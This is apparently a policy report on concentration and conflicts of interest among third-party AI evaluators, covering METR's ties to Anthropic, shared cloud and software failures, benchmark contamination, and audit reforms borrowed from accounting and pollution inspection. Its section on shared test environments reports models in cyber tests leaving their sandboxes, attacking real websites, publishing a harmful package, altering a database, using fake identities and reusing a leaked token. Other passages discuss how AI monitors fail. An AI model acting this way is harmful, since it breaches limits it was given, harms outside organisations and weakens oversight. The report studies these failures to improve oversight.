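Evaluators may see information that is at least as sensitive, so a similar purchase could cause several developers to lose an evaluator at once. METR is a nonprofit and has no shares to sell, but Irregular, the only outside evaluator named as covering cyberattacks for OpenAI, is a private company. If one of OpenAI's rivals bought Irregular, OpenAI might have to find a replacement.

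OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes open-source software for finding weaknesses in AI applications. Users can run it on their own computers, so they don't have to send their results to OpenAI and can keep using an old version. But if OpenAI decides which tests to add in future updates, everyone who relies on those updates could miss the same weaknesses.

Financial ties can compromise even an honest evaluator's independence. Tech Policy Press warns that small evaluators can come to rely on regular contracts from one AI company, and that some may hold shares or receive bonuses tied to a company's financial performance.

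### The case against METR

METR has worked with more of the large developers than any other named evaluator, so doubts about its independence affect the oversight of several companies. In September, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, gave METR as an example, and compared the arrangement to government supervisors sometimes working inside banks. Gyges replied that METR could not do that job because it was too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic could revoke any powers it had.

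Much of the evidence of close ties between evaluators and developers comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees once held senior roles at Coefficient. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

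Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, describes a similar concern about OpenAI. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. This answers the concern that the investigation overlapped with his time on the board, but readers would also need to know when discussions about his appointment began.

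On money, METR mainly replies that it takes no funding from frontier labs. On personal ties, AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from leading labs are well suited to evaluating models. Former employees may know where a company keeps its records and which tests are easy to game. That is a good reason not to ban them from evaluations, but it doesn't justify leaving their former jobs out of a report.

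Replacing METR with another evaluator would bring different conflicts of interest. Curi mentions the contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, and Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. A contractor may want repeat business, and a rival lab may benefit from making a competitor look bad. Using evaluators with different conflicts would at least make them less likely to all stay silent about the same fault.

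METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, asks staff to write down any potential conflicts and how the people concerned contributed to an assessment. Staff then consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust" in the assessment after reading the full details. The test covers friendships and future jobs as well as shares. But METR applies it to itself, and its staff may have grown used to ties that would trouble an outsider.

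### How METR has treated Anthropic

METR's published reviews show what it was willing to say about Anthropic despite these ties. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found the evidence for Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear and suggested more analysis in some places.

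The October 2026 review was much harsher. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

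Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes in response to its comments but changed none of their conclusions. They published the review five days after Anthropic announced METR's new internal access, which 春夏冬 dates to 15 October. METR therefore had valuable access to lose when it criticised Anthropic.

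This is good evidence that METR's ties do not prevent it from criticising Anthropic. It is weaker evidence that the ties have no effect, because the review still accepted the company's main conclusion. The reviewers also relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could not check whether it had left anything out. A second review of the same material by people without such ties would help show whether METR had been too lenient.

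The review also leaves Gyges's other objections largely unanswered. Gyges cites a figure of about 35 METR employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and guesses that only a small fraction work directly on evaluations. A frank review does not give METR more staff or oblige Anthropic to fix the problems METR finds.

In November METR published two more assessments, this time with extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The other assessment estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive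 had just called for slower progress, and Chan and Huamani report that it came as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

But readers could not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions freely, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

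Greater access therefore gave METR more to examine but left readers more dependent on its judgement. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even an honest evaluator's choice between them could affect the result. During the same assessment, one member of the team was discussing a job with Anthropic. Readers know about the talks, but without the redacted evidence they cannot check whether the talks influenced the conclusions.

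## Failures of shared infrastructure and shared tests

A faulty server, software package or test can lead an evaluator to a wrong conclusion even if the evaluator has no ties to the developer. If several evaluators use the same faulty component, they can all be wrong at once. Shared components failed in incidents in 2025 and 2026, some of which interrupted oversight and others only AI services.

### Clouds and networks

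Two outages in late 2025 took down AI services along with many other websites. On 20 October, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, lost the address record for one of its main databases in Northern Virginia, and the AI search service Perplexity went offline. On 18 November, the network company Cloudflare sent its servers a configuration file that was too large for their software, and many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude for hours.

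There appears to be no public account of how these outages affected AI monitors. Losing a shared cloud or model provider does little harm if the agent and its monitor stop together. An outage is more dangerous if it stops the monitor while the agent keeps working on a different cloud. Sharing a cloud can therefore be safer in an outage, but it is worse if an attacker takes over the cloud account, since one break-in could give control of both the agent and the monitor.

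Part of Cloudflare's failure was harder to notice. Some customers' pages kept loading, but Cloudflare's bot-detection system gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that used the score to block bots would have blocked people too. An AI monitor could fail similarly by continuing to return verdicts that no longer mean anything.

Public documents show only part of which cloud providers AI developers and their evaluators use. Anthropic named AWS its primary cloud and training partner in 2024, and OpenAI, which had long relied on Microsoft's cloud, signed a $38 billion agreement with AWS in November 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also built its research platform on AWS, according to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. An AWS outage could therefore interrupt a developer's service and AISI's tests of its models at the same time. This would usually only delay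 the tests, because AISI mostly examines models before release and does not monitor them in use.

Developers use their own monitors to watch agents at work, but no developer appears to say publicly which cloud its monitors run on. OpenAI's coding agents and the in-house model that reviews them may well run on the same host, but this is a guess.

A cloud platform can also fail by giving someone access they should not have. AISI's engineers spent two weeks using AI models to attack a copy of their own platform. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, a model combined five steps to reach other users' work and data. The live platform had the same flaw, which nobody had noticed before. Finding it cost less than £150 in model use. AISI has fixed the flaw but does not say whether anyone had already exploited it.

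The exercise also tested AISI's two alerting systems. The more advanced one flagged some of the agents' activity, but the basic commercial one flagged none, so using both detected no more of these attacks than the advanced one alone would have.

### Software and data suppliers

LiteLLM is a free software package that lets a program send requests to many developers' models through one interface, which is convenient for comparing models or using several as judges. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions containing code that stole passwords and access keys. PyPI, the public registry that distributes most Python software, quarantined the package within a few hours (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

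Even a few hours can matter for such a popular package. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month, an average of about 130,000 an hour. There would have been far fewer victims than downloads, because many downloads are automatic repeats and not all would have fetched the harmful versions.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attackers' campaign to Trivy, a security tool that scans software for vulnerabilities, which they had compromised five days earlier.

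Accessing different models through one package, such as LiteLLM, can undo some of the benefit of using different models. Suppose a company sends its agents' transcripts to judge models from three developers, all through LiteLLM. The judges may have different blind spots, but one compromised package could expose the company's API keys for all three. No evaluator appears to have reported that the attack stole its keys or disrupted its tests, so the known damage is limited to AI companies and their suppliers.

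One known victim was Mercor, which recruits and pays human experts to help train AI models. Gupta names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as its clients in *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist*. Mercor confirmed a security incident on 31 March, and the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data, including source code and a user database. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports that a Mercor spokesperson would not say whether the incident was connected to that claim or whether anyone had accessed customers' data, so it is unclear which, if any, of the four developers lost data.

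The breach would matter more for oversight if the stolen files included test questions or grading guides, since a leak could then spoil several developers' tests at once. Mercor has not confirmed that they did. To foresee the breach, a developer would have had to look beyond Mercor to the free software it used. Kashaf and colleagues traced similar indirect dependencies among websites.

### One test environment, four developers

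The clearest known common-cause failure in AI oversight happened at Irregular, OpenAI's outside tester for cyberattacks. Irregular gives models "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they break into simulated computers to find a hidden piece of data. It told the models they had no internet access, but it had left a connection open. Some models attacked real systems that they mistook for part of the exercise.

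Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a company spokesperson described the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* adds a case at Google, which Google confirmed to The Wall Street Journal. The table draws on these two articles, OpenAI's own account published on 4 August (OpenAI, 2026), and Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026).

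| Developer | Models | What happened outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, plus a fourth case from January | The first three cases affected three organisations. In one of them, 15 real systems ran a harmful package that the model had published |
| OpenAI | Not named | A model broke into a website whose name matched the fictional target's |
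| Meta | A pre-release version of Muse Spark 1.1 | The model read information from a website and changed its database |
| Google | A Gemini model | The model reached systems at three companies in a May test |

Before these disclosures, the announcements that name developers' outside evaluators linked Irregular only with OpenAI. The disclosures show that Irregular served at least four large developers, as many as METR. They also show that Anthropic had at least two outside testers for cyberattacks, Irregular and AISI, rather than one.

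The failure interrupted oversight because Irregular paused the evaluations and Anthropic suspended all its cyber tests that could reach the public internet. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the firm had not configured the isolation controls for these tests because of time pressure, and that it corrected the problem the same day. The known cases run from January to July, so the error must have lasted for months or happened more than once.

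Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Such a misunderstanding can leave each party relying on the other for the same safeguard. The instructions may have made the problem worse, because a model told it is offline has reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise.

The developers' own checks were slow to catch the problem. Anthropic found its first three cases in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the separate attack on Hugging Face. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything. Anthropic reported the January case only in September, and it is unclear whether the July review missed it or did not cover it.

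Irregular would not tell Martin whether any other clients were affected. It is also unclear whether the open connection distorted the test results. A model could have raised its score by finding help on the internet, or lowered it by wasting effort on the wrong target.

AISI had a similar problem in the same week for a different reason. AISI says that from 25 July it tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. It had deliberately turned on internet access so that the models could download tools, as a real attacker would. It named several systems as out of bounds but did not explain which uses of the internet were allowed.

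AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, including Mythos 5's use of fake identities. Two of the 19 involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour.

In one of these events, GPT-5.6 Sol found an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, and used it in its own attempt. AISI had run the models separately, but because they shared the internet, one model's actions changed what the other could do. The two results were therefore not fully independent.

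OpenAI heard from Irregular on 29 July, the day after AISI stopped its tests. Problems had interrupted the work of two of OpenAI's outside cyber testers within about a day. The testers had made different mistakes, but both had ended up relying on the models to stay inside the exercise.

### Faults in access to the model

Even an evaluator with permission to test a model needs a reliable connection to it. Developers often limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time, and some requests fail. Suppose a model can solve 120 of an evaluator's 200 tasks, but 30 requests fail at random and the evaluator's software counts those as wrong answers. The model's score would fall from 60% to about 51%. A second evaluator with the same connection and software would get a similar score.

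A safeguard the developer left on by mistake could have the same effect, because the software may count a refusal as an inability. In a test of dangerous abilities, these errors make the model look safer than it is. There appear to be no public figures on how often they have spoiled an evaluation, but evaluators can guard against them by counting failed requests and refusals separately from wrong answers.

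The model can also change after the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it and people use it in new ways. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. Automated checks would monitor the model's interface for changes in behavior, and a major event, such as a new release, would trigger a new review.

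Evaluators that share no staff, money or methods can still depend on the same version of a model. If five evaluators have tested that version, one update can make all five reports out of date at once. If the developer updates the model between two tests without announcing it, the evaluators might disagree because they tested different systems under one name, and a reader could wrongly conclude that one of them had made a mistake.

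### The same software and the same questions

AISI also maintains Inspect, free software for building and running AI evaluations. AISI used it to build the agent that attacked AISI's own cloud platform. Apollo Research announced in 2024 that it was adopting Inspect, and METR has since switched to it from its own software. If Inspect recorded or scored results wrongly, the error could affect all three organisations. No complete public list of Inspect's users appears to exist.

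New evaluators may adopt the same tools by default. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a guide for outside evaluators, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It advises most evaluators to start by surveying public benchmarks, and notes that Inspect and Moonshot, a similar program from Singapore, come with many of them installed. It also says that automated tests, which a language model often grades, are likely to be among the first that new evaluators run. Several new evaluators could reasonably follow this advice and end up with the same software, questions and grading model.

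The guide describes two ways a public benchmark loses its value. A benchmark becomes saturated when leading models all score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish them. It becomes contaminated when developers train models on its questions, which can raise the models' scores without making them more capable. Research from 2021, which Dave and colleagues cite, found that researchers tend to rely on a few well-known datasets, so losing one of these benchmarks can affect many evaluations.

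SWE-bench Verified is a well-known example. It tests models on 500 real problems in open-source software and runs code to check whether each solution works. OpenAI released it in 2024 after paying software developers to remove unfair problems from an older benchmark. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reported scores on it when they released new models. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

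Overly strict tests lower a model's score, and memorised answers raise it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and the tests for ten of them accept only the original programmer's exact approach. A model that could solve every problem but had never seen the answers would score about 90. A weaker model that had memorised some answers might also score 90. Everyone who ran the benchmark would get the same misleading result.

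Such errors matter for oversight because evaluators use benchmark scores to judge whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, for example, relied partly on scores from Anthropic.

Keeping questions private reduces contamination, but fewer people can then check them for mistakes. In their simulation, Dave and colleagues found that withholding a benchmark's questions and their weights brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks. On a few, it widened the gap because the hidden questions gave more weight to abilities that users needed less. They present the simulation as a source of ideas to test, not as a forecast.

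### The setup error in the UK's hardest cyber test

Evaluators can also make mistakes in tests that no model has seen. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

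AISI also disclosed that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than intended. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models could make their connections look as if they came from inside the network, which let them reach protected systems without first breaking into the externally facing machines.

The results therefore do not show that the models could have completed the whole attack as AISI had planned it. They are still good evidence about the later stages, because the models had to defeat well-protected internal systems. The models did this by running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. The gap between the new models and GPT-5.6 Sol also remains, although some of it could reflect the new models' skill at exploiting the router error. AISI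 still judged that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both new models "Critical", its most serious level of cyber ability.

AISI turned off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections, and nobody was responding to alarms, so the attack was easier than it would be against a company with similar defences and a security team. But AISI notes that the models could have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide.

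Three organisations had worked on Zero Energy, yet the router error was still there when the tests began. One likely reason is that the NCSC reviewed the design, which can be sound even when someone sets up a router incorrectly. Catching the error before testing would have required someone to check the finished network, for example by trying to reach the protected systems from the models' starting point.

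The error also affects future comparisons. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the institute expects to test other developers' models. If AISI leaves the router as it is, every developer's results will have the same flaw. If it fixes the router, new results will not be comparable with OpenAI's unless it repeats the earlier runs. At the median costs of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, repeating all 23 successful runs would cost roughly $6,700 in model use, little compared with five months of work on the network.

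### The case for common tools

The main argument for sharing tests is that it makes results comparable. If two evaluators use different questions and graders, a reader cannot tell whether different scores reflect the models or the tests. The International Network's guide therefore says evaluators who compare models should always grade answers the same way, though they may adapt their prompts to bring out each model's best performance. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agreeing on methods should make evaluations from different institutes easier to compare.

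Shared tools also save work. Few evaluators could spend five months building their own version of Zero Energy, and a small team that writes all its own software may introduce more errors than it avoids. A new evaluator that uses an established benchmark can check its setup by trying to reproduce published scores.

More people can look for faults in a public tool, but they find some faults much faster than others. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM within hours, whereas about 18 months passed between the release of SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's announcement of its faults. A wrong benchmark score can be harder to notice because it may look like any other score, while people whose passwords are stolen have a reason to investigate.

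As with a shared base model, one repair can protect every user. When Irregular closed the internet connection, it removed the danger for all its clients. It could also tell OpenAI that other developers had been affected, which separate testers might never have discovered. But the public learned about these cases mainly from the developers, one at a time, and still does not know whether the list is complete.

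Sharing a tool is safer when evaluators also check its results another way. The guide recommends comparing automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample, and using automated tests alongside other kinds. Evaluators can also share only part of a test. If two evaluators use Inspect but write their own questions, a fault in Inspect could still mislead both, but a leak of one evaluator's questions would not affect the other's test.

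## What other inspection industries show, and the remedies proposed for AI

Accountants, credit rating agencies and pollution inspectors have long worked for the companies they inspect. Two financial scandals show how that arrangement can fail, and a field experiment in India tested a way to fix it.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. If Andersen upset Enron's managers, it could lose both kinds of work. Fox News (2015) reports that Andersen's staff discussed the conflicts of interest facing Enron's finance chief, who was earning money from a partnership while working for Enron. They judged the risks manageable and estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept the client even after a whistleblower, Sherron Watkins,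 raised concerns about Enron's hidden deals.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The following year, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm gave up its licences. According to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*, the other national accounting firms bought most of Andersen's practices. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but by then little of the firm remained.

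By 2003, the "Big Five" accounting firms had become four. In *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), the US General Accounting Office found that those four audited more than 78% of American public companies, which together accounted for 99% of all public companies' sales. Punishing one firm had left companies with fewer auditors to choose from and made it harder for regulators to close another.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine them. The act barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, although those companies still choose and pay them. It also required the partners in charge of an audit to hand over after five years, and members of an audit team to wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client. According to *Truth-Telling by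 Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), three former chairmen of the main financial regulator wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not agree.

Kalkar and colleagues would apply the consulting ban to AI, so that an evaluator could not sell a developer advice on fixing the problems it finds.

### Credit ratings before 2008

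Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, issued well over 90% of American ratings. The bank selling a security paid for its rating. If one agency refused the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues describe.

The agencies also made similar assumptions. Many of the securities were shares in large pools of mortgages, and their safety depended on how many borrowers would default at the same time. The agencies estimated this largely from years in which house prices had not fallen nationwide.

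To see how much that assumption matters, suppose a pool contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and investors lose money only if more than 15 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 27,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a national slump, and each borrower has a 32% chance of default in a slump and a 2% chance otherwise. The average chance of default is still 5%, but the chance of a loss is about 10%. Three agencies that all left out the slump would give the same wrong answer, and each would seem to confirm the others.

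The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

Pressure and shared error are hard to separate in these figures, but two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite found signs of pressure. In one, an agency's monitoring team judged securities more accurately than the team that dealt with customers, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

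A better model would not have stopped banks from shopping around for a favorable rating. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their ratings upfront, which addressed the shopping but did not correct the assumption about house prices.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire outside auditors since 1996. The rules barred an audit firm from inspecting the same plant for more than three years in a row, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

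Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things there:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
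- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

At the other plants, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. For soot and other particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from changing auditors' incentives rather than finding more honest auditors.

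The plants also cut their pollution by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases just above the limit.

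In 2015 Gujarat extended the reforms across the state. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither they nor officials can choose who inspects whom.

The experiment is strong evidence that the way a company hires and pays its inspectors can corrupt their reports, and that a regulator can fix this. It is less clear how much similar changes would improve AI evaluation. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. They argue that the parts support one another, since without surprise checks an auditor could take the higher fee and still file inaccurate reports. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect.

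The surprise checks depended on something definite to measure. If an auditor recorded a false sulphur dioxide figure, a second visit could expose it. No instrument gives a comparable reading of whether a model would deceive its developer. The engineering colleges also used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so an error built into those procedures would have affected both readings. The experiment therefore tested remedies for pressure on auditors and could not show whether those remedies help with shared blind spots.

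Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to assign in the first year, whereas some AI risks have only one or two known evaluators. An auditor could inspect a plant in three one-day visits, but an AI evaluator may need weeks to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. They also warn that the benefits might shrink over time if the people doing surprise checks began to collude with auditors.

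### Six remedies and three kinds of harm

The table shows how each remedy would affect outages, blind spots and pressure among AI evaluators and monitors.

| Remedy | Outages | Shared blind spots | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Worse if the fund fails | No direct effect | Strong help |
| Random assignment | No effect | Some help over several years | Strong help, if there are enough evaluators |
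| Cooling-off periods | Can worsen staff shortages | Little effect | Some help |
| A second evaluator for each risk | Help | Help, if the methods differ | Help, if the company does not choose both |
| Monitors from another maker | Help, if they run on a separate host | Some help | Little effect |
| A register of suppliers | Shows where to add backups | Shows shared models, but not shared errors | Shows shared funders |

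**Pooled funding.** A 2025 article in Tech Policy Press proposed that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. For a leading company, a contribution of 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI would be roughly $10 million to $50 million. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A fund could have paid for that access. But METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, and changing who paid would not have removed any blind spot the two models shared.

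The fund could become a single point of failure, because every evaluator that relied on it would be affected if it ran out of money or fell under a company's influence. Kalkar and colleagues propose making contributions compulsory, keeping AI companies and evaluators out of the fund's management, and setting aside a reserve for repeat tests that neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto. They contrast this with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to replenish the trust.

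Brundage and colleagues also list insurers and business customers as possible payers. They found too little evidence to recommend any one model.

**Random assignment.** A company that cannot pick its evaluator cannot reward a lenient one with repeat business. Changing evaluators regularly can also help find faults that some of them would miss. Suppose only one of four qualified evaluators uses a method that can detect a certain fault. If a random draw assigns the company one evaluator permanently, the chance of ever finding the fault is 25%. If the fault persists, a new draw each year raises the chance to 58% after three years, and a yearly rotation that repeats no evaluator raises it to 75%.

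Purely random assignment would be unwise where evaluators have different skills, because a biosecurity team may know little about cyberattacks. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a committee choose among qualified bidders, using rotation or open competition. A company could object to an evaluator because of a conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not choose the replacement. If only one organisation is qualified, the method of assignment makes no difference.

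**Cooling-off periods.** Brundage and colleagues want people to wait before moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. A waiting period makes it harder for a developer to influence an evaluator with the prospect of a job. It does less about friendships or shared beliefs, which may outlast it. Gujarat's three-year limit, a related safeguard, did not stop auditors from filing false reports for plants that still chose and paid them.

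Waiting periods also make scarce staff unavailable. One way to limit this would be to bar a former OpenAI employee from evaluating OpenAI for a few years while letting them evaluate Google. Having worked for a rival could still be a conflict of interest, so the evaluator would have to disclose the earlier job.

**A second evaluator for each risk.** A second evaluator is most useful where there is only one, as in biology at OpenAI and Anthropic. How much it adds depends on its task. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguishes assessors who check the developer's evaluation from those who use their own methods. Assessors who check the developer's evaluation can find calculation mistakes or weak reasoning, but if the developer's test measures the wrong thing, repeating it will produce the same misleading result. The second evaluator should therefore choose at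 least some of its own tests.

**Monitors from another maker.** A monitor from an unrelated supplier can keep working when the developer's own model fails, if it also runs on separate infrastructure. The experiments on model diversity suggest that such a monitor would help only modestly with ordinary mistakes. It would give almost no protection against pressure, because the developer would still write its instructions and decide when it raises an alarm.

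The developer could avoid sending internal records to a competitor by running another company's downloadable model on its own servers, but then the agent and the monitor might share a host.

**A register of suppliers.** Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The register also covers important subcontractors. Regulators can combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms share. In November 2025 they named 19 suppliers as critical to the financial system, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and they now supervise all 19 directly.

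A register for AI oversight would need to cover more than technology contracts. Each evaluator or monitoring service could list its base models, judge models, hosts, main tests and largest funders. A regulator could hold the full register and publish a summary, much as Carlucci and colleagues propose for developers' operational data. The register would help the regulator choose a remedy, though it would not fix the dependencies itself.

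Even if the law guarantees the five invented evaluators access, they would all stop if judge model J and funder F both failed. Suppose there is enough money for one evaluator to switch to a different judge. If Cedar switches, the same two failures still stop everyone, because Cedar also depends on F. If Birch switches, stopping everyone takes three failures, because Birch has its own endowment. Moving all five to a single pooled fund would mean that one failure could stop them all, unless they had savings or another source of money.

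### Current rules

Most of the rules now taking effect cover who may evaluate AI and whether companies must hire an evaluator, but few address the dependencies that evaluators share.

| Rule | Main requirement | Who chooses the evaluator | Likely effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State approval and registration of evaluators | No evaluation required | Could bring in more evaluators |
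| Connecticut HB 5222 | Pilot with at most five approved bodies | Companies take part voluntarily | Limits the number |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of large frontier developers from 2028 | The developer | More work, but several developers can share an auditor |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation, if the developer can find a qualified evaluator | The developer | Raises demand, with an exception when evaluators are scarce |
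| White House commitments | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | The company | Favours established firms in the short term |

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Unlike Connecticut, California does not limit how many organisations the state can approve under the law. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. If the state also asked auditors which models and tools they use, the register could begin to reveal common dependencies.

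Connecticut's limit of five assessors may be reasonable for a pilot, because the state can supervise a small group closely. But a company that passes an assessment can use it as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit, which gives companies a reason to prefer the most lenient assessor. Nothing in Kalkar and colleagues' account of the law suggests that the state will assign assessors to companies.

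Illinois has gone furthest by requiring independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them. The Illinois law also has rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers must give auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. This weakens one of the main common dependencies, the developer's freedom to refuse access, but only for the official auditor.

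The Illinois law deals less well with payment. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and that the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still hires the auditor each year, so an auditor who hopes to be rehired has the same incentive to report favorable results as the auditors in Gujarat had before the reform. Illinois could keep the yearly audit but have a public body assign the auditor.

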